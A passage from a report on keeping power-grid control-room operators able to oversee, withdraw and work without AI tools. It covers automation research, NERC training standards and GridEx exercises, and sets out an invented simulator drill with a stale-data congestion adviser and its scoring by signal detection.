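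Displays that show what automation is doing have had mixed results in experiments. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that such displays helped with automation of individual components, but its third experiment did not reproduce the benefit for automation that carried out procedures. These results concern conventional automation, but an AI tool that performs a whole switching sequence resembles the automation in the third experiment. Wenskovitch and colleagues concluded that making ACAT more transparent might not be enough to build trust, because its recommendations also had to improve.

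Operators can read a confidence figure almost instantly and could use it to decide which recommendations to check. If the tool marked one recommendation in five as uncertain, checking only those would cut the 80 minutes per shift to 16. But this would catch only the mistakes in recommendations marked as uncertain. The outdated limit on line B looks like ordinary data, so the tool would probably report high confidence.

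Operators could also choose their own action before seeing the tool's. This would probably help, because choosing an action forces people to think about the state of the grid. The 2014 meta-analysis gives the same explanation for why people seemed to cope so badly with losing automation that chose for them. In the example, an operator planning how to relieve line A would have to consider where its power would go, and would be more likely to remember the damaged clamp.

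The drawback is the time it takes. The participant in the laboratory pilot needed about 5 to 10 minutes to solve each scenario unaided at the first attempt. At 8 minutes each, working out 20 decisions per shift would take 160 minutes, twice as long as checking the tool's recommendations. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer advice made overall performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer.

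Doing this for every recommendation would cancel most of the tool's benefit. Doing it for two of the 20, chosen at random, would take about 16 minutes per shift. This would directly catch few bad recommendations, but it would keep the operator used to making such decisions. For urgent problems with a 15-minute limit, it would be better to show the advice and the assumptions behind it immediately.

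### Keeping people active or relying on automatic fallback

Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift. Some operators would welcome this. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present. The meta-analysis similarly recommends that people who may have to take over keep some part in choosing and carrying out the actions.

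Having operators handle some activations themselves may add little error to balancing. If Swissgrid's operators handled one activation in ten and forecast as well as they did in the company's comparison with the autopilot, the average error would rise from 51 megawatts to 54. That increase seems worth accepting to keep every shift in practice, as long as the operators' turns include some difficult hours. Operators who took over only on quiet nights would get little experience of the situations in which the tool is most likely to fail.

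Advocates of automatic fallback point out that some grid events are too fast for even well-practised operators. Sharma and Pursiainen made this argument about balancing within milliseconds. Bainbridge likewise argued that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response "whatever the investment needed", and that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

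Slower tasks may also be getting harder to do manually. Koster and colleagues report that renewable energy is causing more frequent congestion and narrower safety margins, which leaves operators with more decisions to make. Practice may not make up for the added difficulty. Bainbridge cites experiments in which people controlled a single variable better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex simulated cockpit. In another study, people left most of the work to the computer when they had little to do and overrode it much more often when they were busy. An operator who did the same would take control from an AI tool when manual control is hardest.

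Bainbridge's argument also applies to automatic fallback. The fallback handles the failures its designers foresaw and leaves the others to people, who now get even fewer chances to practise. A company that adds a good fallback will have fewer handovers to people, but those that remain will be harder.

A company has to decide separately for each task how much people should do, rather than choose a medium level of automation for the whole control room. The same shift might use an AI forecast, approve a switching plan and supervise an autopilot. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation report that describes a similar mixture in cockpits. Several airlines that had ranked their cockpit automation in fixed levels gave up the ranking because pilots combine the functions in ways that don't fit a single scale.

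For most of these tasks, the company needs both automatic fallback and practised operators. If conventional controls can hold the grid steady for 30 minutes after the AI tool stops, the system operator has time to assess the grid before making any large decision, and regular practice will help them use that time well. If those controls can hold it for only five minutes, even a practised operator is unlikely to be ready in time, and the company needs a longer-lasting fallback, more reserve or a smaller role for the tool.

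The Swiss autopilot is a real-world test of this choice. Swissgrid describes the AI as taking over routine work "while the System Operator maintains an overview". Bainbridge thought people were worst at watching, and the laboratory results give some support to that view. Swissgrid's safety after a failure therefore depends more on how long the automatic reserve would last while operators caught up than on how attentively they watch.

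## Training operators to spot malfunctions and work without the tool

A fallback that holds the grid steady for 30 minutes helps only if the system operator knows what to do in that time. This takes four skills, and people can have one and lack another. FirstEnergy's operators in 2003, for example, could run their grid by hand but didn't notice that their alarms had stopped working.

| Skill | Example | Who needs it |
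|---|---|---|
| Knowing the tool's limits | The demand forecast has never trained on a day this hot | System operators, planners, the engineers who retrain the tool |
| Noticing that it is wrong | The tool counts a line as in service that SCADA shows as open | System operators, and engineers who watch its inputs and errors |
| Deciding to withdraw it | Blocking the tool before anyone knows the cause | System operators, and supervisors who have to back them |
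| Running the grid without it | Ordering reserve by telephone | System operators, plant staff and field crews |

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend teaching staff the basics of AI and what to do when its output is invalid. Control desk operators would probably find facts about their particular tool more useful than a general lesson on neural networks. They might need to know that the congestion tool reads line limits from a database that engineers update once a day, or that the forecast keeps getting new time stamps even after weather data stop arriving.

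Engineers who restore an AI tool should also make a habit of asking the people who use it whether its output makes sense. After the support staff in Ohio restarted the server, they trusted diagnostics that showed every process running, and nobody asked the operators whether alarms were arriving.

### Certificates, task lists and simulators

Neither of NERC's two main standards on operator qualifications and training mentions AI or requires practice with a failed AI tool. NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* (PER-003-2) requires companies to have NERC-certified staff at their real-time desks. The certificate shows minimum competency in eight areas for reliability coordinators, five for transmission operators and four for balancing authorities, including emergency operations in each case.

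Someone without a certificate may do reliability work, such as ordering reserve, only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same desk. The standard sets no such condition for software that places the same orders.

NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* (PER-005-2) requires each company to list its real-time reliability tasks, review the list every year and train its system operators accordingly. The company must verify at least once that its operators can perform each task they are assigned, and it must do so within six months of adding or changing a task.

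A company could use this list to require operators to practise without AI. If it listed "balance the area without the autopilot" as a task, it would have to teach and verify that skill. But the standard lets the company word the list itself. An operator who passed a check on manual balancing in 2020 might never have to repeat it, even if software has done the balancing since, unless the company treats the switch to software as a change to the task.

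The simulator requirement applies only to companies responsible for certain critical limits whose violation could start a cascade of failures. These companies must provide emergency training on a simulator or other technology that reproduces the grid's behaviour. The simulation doesn't have to include the control room's AI tools, so a company could comply without ever showing its operators a misleading recommendation from one.

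An earlier version of the standard required at least 32 hours of emergency training a year. FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014) approved the present version without that minimum. NERC had called the minimum unnecessary because each company should work out its own training needs. PJM criticised the standard for focusing on individual training records and paperwork, and preferred to have an outside body accredit whole training programmes. FERC replied that companies could use accredited programmes that also met the standard's requirements.

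The standard does not cover the engineers who support energy management system (EMS) software. The reason, published in NERC's (2014) record of comments on the draft, was that a review of more than 263 events had found only two that involved a training issue. This is weak evidence, because the review seems to have included events of every kind, not just software failures. One commenter argued that the same data would also justify excluding operations support staff, such as outage planners, whom the standard does cover.

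FERC accepted the exclusion but told NERC to reassess it if later events weighed against it. At least one since then has, when a network team accidentally cut off a control room's SCADA data. According to FERC, the task force on the 2003 blackout had urged broader training, so that operators, IT support staff and their supervisors could "recognize and respond to abnormal automation system activity". The current standard does not require such training for an engineer who retrains an AI forecasting model unless they also plan outages or set operating limits.

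### Evacuation drills and GridEx

If a company leaves its AI tools out of the backup control centre, the yearly test there lets operators practise working without them, but it may involve only the crew on shift. If the company has six crews and a different one takes part each year, each crew gets this practice once every six years.

GridEx, the North American power industry's largest security exercise, takes place every two years. *GridEx VIII* (2025), from the regional reliability body MRO, reports that more than 370 organisations took part in November 2025, up from about 250 in 2023. Companies too small to run a full exercise can use the materials afterwards. The scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026). ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* lists some of the resulting recommendations,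 which concern the power needs of military sites and communication between reliability coordinators and industry leaders.

Participants in the 2023 exercise considered a complete loss of the data links between control rooms. The American Public Power Association reports that they advised the industry to evaluate ways to keep the grid running with minimal data and manual methods.

GridEx involves hundreds of organisations, so it is well suited to testing coordination but is a poor way to find out whether one operator would notice a wrong line status. It also concentrates on cyber and physical attacks, so a forecast that gradually gets worse without an attacker is outside its main purpose. The next exercise is in 2027.

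### What people learn from seeing a tool fail

Psychologists have tested whether people check an automated aid more carefully after seeing it fail. The experiments used simulated industrial processes and conventional aids, so they apply to grid AI only by analogy.

In a study published in 2008, researchers had 24 people supervise a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended remedies. They measured how much information each person looked up before accepting a diagnosis, and then had the aid give a wrong one. Participants generally checked too little, and those who followed the wrong advice tended to have checked the least. Participants who had experienced failures of the aid during training checked significantly more, but some still checked too little.

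Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether experiencing one kind of failure in training prepares operators for another. Their aid raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some of the 24 participants experienced the aid missing faults, while the others only heard that it might fail. Those who had experienced misses monitored the process more carefully when the aid raised no alarm, and overlooked fewer faults. But they didn't check its diagnoses any more carefully than the others did, and followed wrong ones just as readily.

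The participants had learned that the alarm could stay silent, but they hadn't learned that the diagnosis could be wrong. If this holds for grids, practising with an AI tool that stops working would do little to prepare operators for a tool that gives bad advice. However, the experiment had only 12 people in each group, so the difference would have had to be about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The training may still have had a smaller effect on how people treated diagnoses.

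*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of many such studies, reaches more pessimistic conclusions: simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and training or instructions can't prevent automation bias. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners. Automation bias also affects teams, so having a second person at the desk won't necessarily prevent it.

The review and the experiments are compatible, because training can reduce a problem without preventing it. They also use the word "training" differently. Practising with a working tool teaches people to expect it to work, and a warning that it may fail is easy to forget. Seeing it fail seems to have more effect, at least on how people handle that type of failure.

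To learn how a tool fails, trainees also have to find the cause. After an exercise with frozen data, the instructor can replay the screens and ask when the first clue appeared, where else the operator could have looked, and which other tools use the same data. Tracing one stale input to its source teaches operators where to look for the next. If they only see the tool fail, they may just become more suspicious of everything it recommends.

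### Skills that fade without use

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails, but give no figures on how quickly this happens.

Automation may leave operators with little practice. If a system operator used to order reserve 25 times a week and software now handles 96% of those orders, the operator places one a week. That order may also be unusual, for example if it comes up only when the software is down for maintenance.

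Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) point out in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* that an operator may go a whole career without performing certain high-impact tasks, yet must still be able to do them. Such rare tasks existed long before AI, and an AI tool that takes over routine work adds more.

A company can measure how much manual skill its own operators lose without practice. Testing the same people every month would hide the loss, because each test is also practice, so it would be better to divide the operators into groups and test each group after a different gap. One group might balance a simulated grid by hand after three months without practice, another after six and a third after twelve. If the average error was 40 megawatts after three months, 45 after six and 90 after twelve, the company would have good reason to schedule practice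 at least every six months.

The company should test diagnosis separately from manual control. An operator might still calculate area control error (ACE) and order the right amount of power, but no longer have a feel for what the grid normally looks like at 18:00 on a hot Tuesday. Without that, they would have trouble noticing a wrong forecast.

### A simulator exercise with an outdated line status

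In this invented exercise, a city receives its power over four identical lines, A to D, each with a limit of 400 megawatts. Line C went out for urgent repairs at 16:50, and SCADA correctly shows it as open. But the line data feed to the AI congestion adviser froze at 16:45, so the adviser still counts line C as in service.

The city is importing 700 megawatts at 17:30, and imports are rising by 4 megawatts per minute. With three lines in service, the N-1 rule allows imports of up to 800 megawatts, because if one line fails, the other two can carry 400 each. A transformer in a neighbouring district is on course to reach its limit at 18:10.

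At 17:35 the adviser recommends moving line D to that district to relieve the transformer. Line C is out of service, so the move would leave the city with only lines A and B. If C were in service, the city would still have three lines and the plan would be good. Without it, A and B would each carry 360 megawatts, or 90% of their limit, so the live readings would look acceptable. But if either line failed, the other would have to carry 720 megawatts, or 180% of its limit.

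A safe alternative is to use two other power plants, which the operator has to order by 17:55. A plant in the city can raise its output by 5 megawatts per minute, up to 200 megawatts more, and a small plant in the district can relieve the transformer but takes 15 minutes to start.

| Time | City imports (MW) | Event or clue | Expected action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:30 | 700 | Shift notes mention that line C is out | Read the notes |
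| 17:35 | 720 | The adviser recommends moving line D; its diagram shows line C in service as of 16:45 | Test the plan in the conventional power-flow program |
| 17:38 | 732 | A power plant calls about an unrelated fault | Take the call without approving the plan unchecked |
| 17:41 | 744 | The repair crew says that line C will be out until 20:00 | Compare this with the adviser's diagram |
| 17:45 | 760 | The adviser expects 190 MW on line C; SCADA shows 0 | By now, announce the fault, block the adviser and call an engineer |
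| 17:55 | 800 | Imports reach the N-1 limit if nobody has acted | By now, order both plants |
| 18:05 | Depends on the orders | The adviser's data recover and its advice looks sensible | Keep it blocked until the engineer finds the cause |
| 18:10 | Depends on the orders | Line A trips | Check lines B and D, then work on restoring N-1 security |
| 18:15 | | The exercise ends | |

The exercise includes the call at 17:38 because complacency occurs when other work competes for the operator's attention. Cassiadoro and colleagues note that operators often have to do several tasks at once during an event, each with its own deadline. Without interruptions, the wrong line status would be too easy to spot.

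When line A trips, the loads on the remaining lines show what the operator did. If they rejected the plan and ordered the city plant at 17:50, imports are 760 megawatts, and lines B and D carry 380 each, within their limits. If they rejected the plan but did nothing else, lines B and D each carry 430 megawatts, or 107.5% of their limit. If they approved the plan and did nothing else, line B alone carries 860 megawatts, more than twice its limit.

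Small delays also matter. If the operator calls on the city plant at 18:00, five minutes late, imports have already reached 820 megawatts. The plant's output rises only 1 megawatt per minute faster than demand, so without the trip the grid would break the N-1 rule until 18:20, or for 25 minutes in all.

### Measuring detection and false withdrawals

NERC's training standard comes with advice to define good performance in measurable or observable terms, such as how quickly or accurately someone must do a task. For this exercise, the company could require the operator to block the adviser within 10 minutes of its bad recommendation and keep the grid within the N-1 rule throughout.

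The instructors should record detection time and decision time separately. Detection time runs from 17:35 until the operator says something is wrong with the advisory tool, and decision time runs from then until they block it. A long detection time suggests the operator needs practice in checking the tool's inputs. If they spot the fault quickly but take ten minutes to block the tool, they may be unsure whether they have the authority. The instructors should also count the minutes outside the N-1 rule and note whether anyone restored the tool too early.

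They also need to ask why the operator rejected the plan. An operator who dislikes moving line D would score well without having noticed the fault.

To measure false withdrawals, the company has to include runs in which the adviser works properly. Suppose 24 operators each do one faulty run and three healthy ones, in random order. Before training, they withdraw the adviser in 12 of the 24 faulty runs and 4 of the 72 healthy ones. After training, they withdraw it in 20 of the faulty runs, but also in 24 of the healthy ones.

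A standard measure from signal detection theory separates better judgement from greater suspicion:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of faulty runs in which operators withdraw the tool, and F is the share of healthy runs in which they do so. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. In the example, d′ falls from about 1.6 to 1.4. The operators have become more suspicious but no better at telling a faulty tool from a healthy one. If they had withdrawn it in only 4 healthy runs after training, d′ would have risen to about 2.6. With only 24 operators, the fall from 1.6 to 1.4 could easily be due to chance.

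### Surprise, coverage and distrust

Announced drills can make operators look better prepared than they are, because people who expect a fault look for one. In these exercises one run in four is faulty, while on the job operators might see one harmful recommendation in 500. The company can reduce this effect by hiding faults in ordinary simulator sessions and changing the scenario before crews can tell each other about it. Comparing detection times in announced and unannounced runs would show how much the announcement helped.

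Even an unannounced fault in a simulator is an incomplete test, because everyone there expects something to happen and a 45-minute session can't reproduce the trust that builds up over months of good advice. Feeding false data to a live control room would be too dangerous, but a shift supervisor could switch off a working tool without warning on a quiet afternoon, with enough reserve and an engineer standing by. This would show whether the operators can work without the tool at short notice, but not whether they would notice a fault.

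Failures have too many possible causes for a company to rehearse them all, but it can rehearse the symptoms. An operator sees much the same frozen output whether a cable, a server or a software update caused it. Each of the five symptoms described earlier would need at least one exercise, because Bahner and colleagues found that experience with one type of failure didn't help with another.

If a control room has four AI tools and each can fail in all five ways, it needs 20 exercises. At 90 minutes each, including the discussion afterwards, that is 30 hours per operator, almost as much as the 32 hours a year that NERC once required for all emergency training. Spread over three years, that is 10 hours a year. A company without time for this might start with the exercises on bad advice and wrong commands, because those failures are much harder to notice than a stopped tool.

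Too much failure training might make operators distrust a good tool. *Humans and Automation*, a paper on how people use and misuse automation, identifies false alarms as a common reason for neglecting it. An operator who has seen the tool fail in every exercise might similarly come to ignore its good advice. Exercises in which the tool works properly help prevent this too, particularly those in which it recommends something odd that turns out to be right.

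How much suspicion is useful depends on what a mistake costs. Let w be the cost of withdrawing a healthy tool, m the extra cost of leaving a faulty one in charge, and p the probability that it is faulty. Withdrawing the tool is the cheaper choice on average if

p > w / (w + m)

If a needless withdrawal costs 20,000 euros and an unnoticed fault costs 2 million, the operator should withdraw the tool as soon as they think the chance of a fault is above about 1%. Most withdrawals could then be unnecessary even if every operator judged the odds correctly. If an unnoticed fault would cost only 60,000 euros, the threshold would be 25%, and it would make more sense to check the tool's inputs first. Managers who want operators to act on a small suspicion therefore can't treat every unnecessary withdrawal as an error, or operators will soon learn to wait until they are sure.
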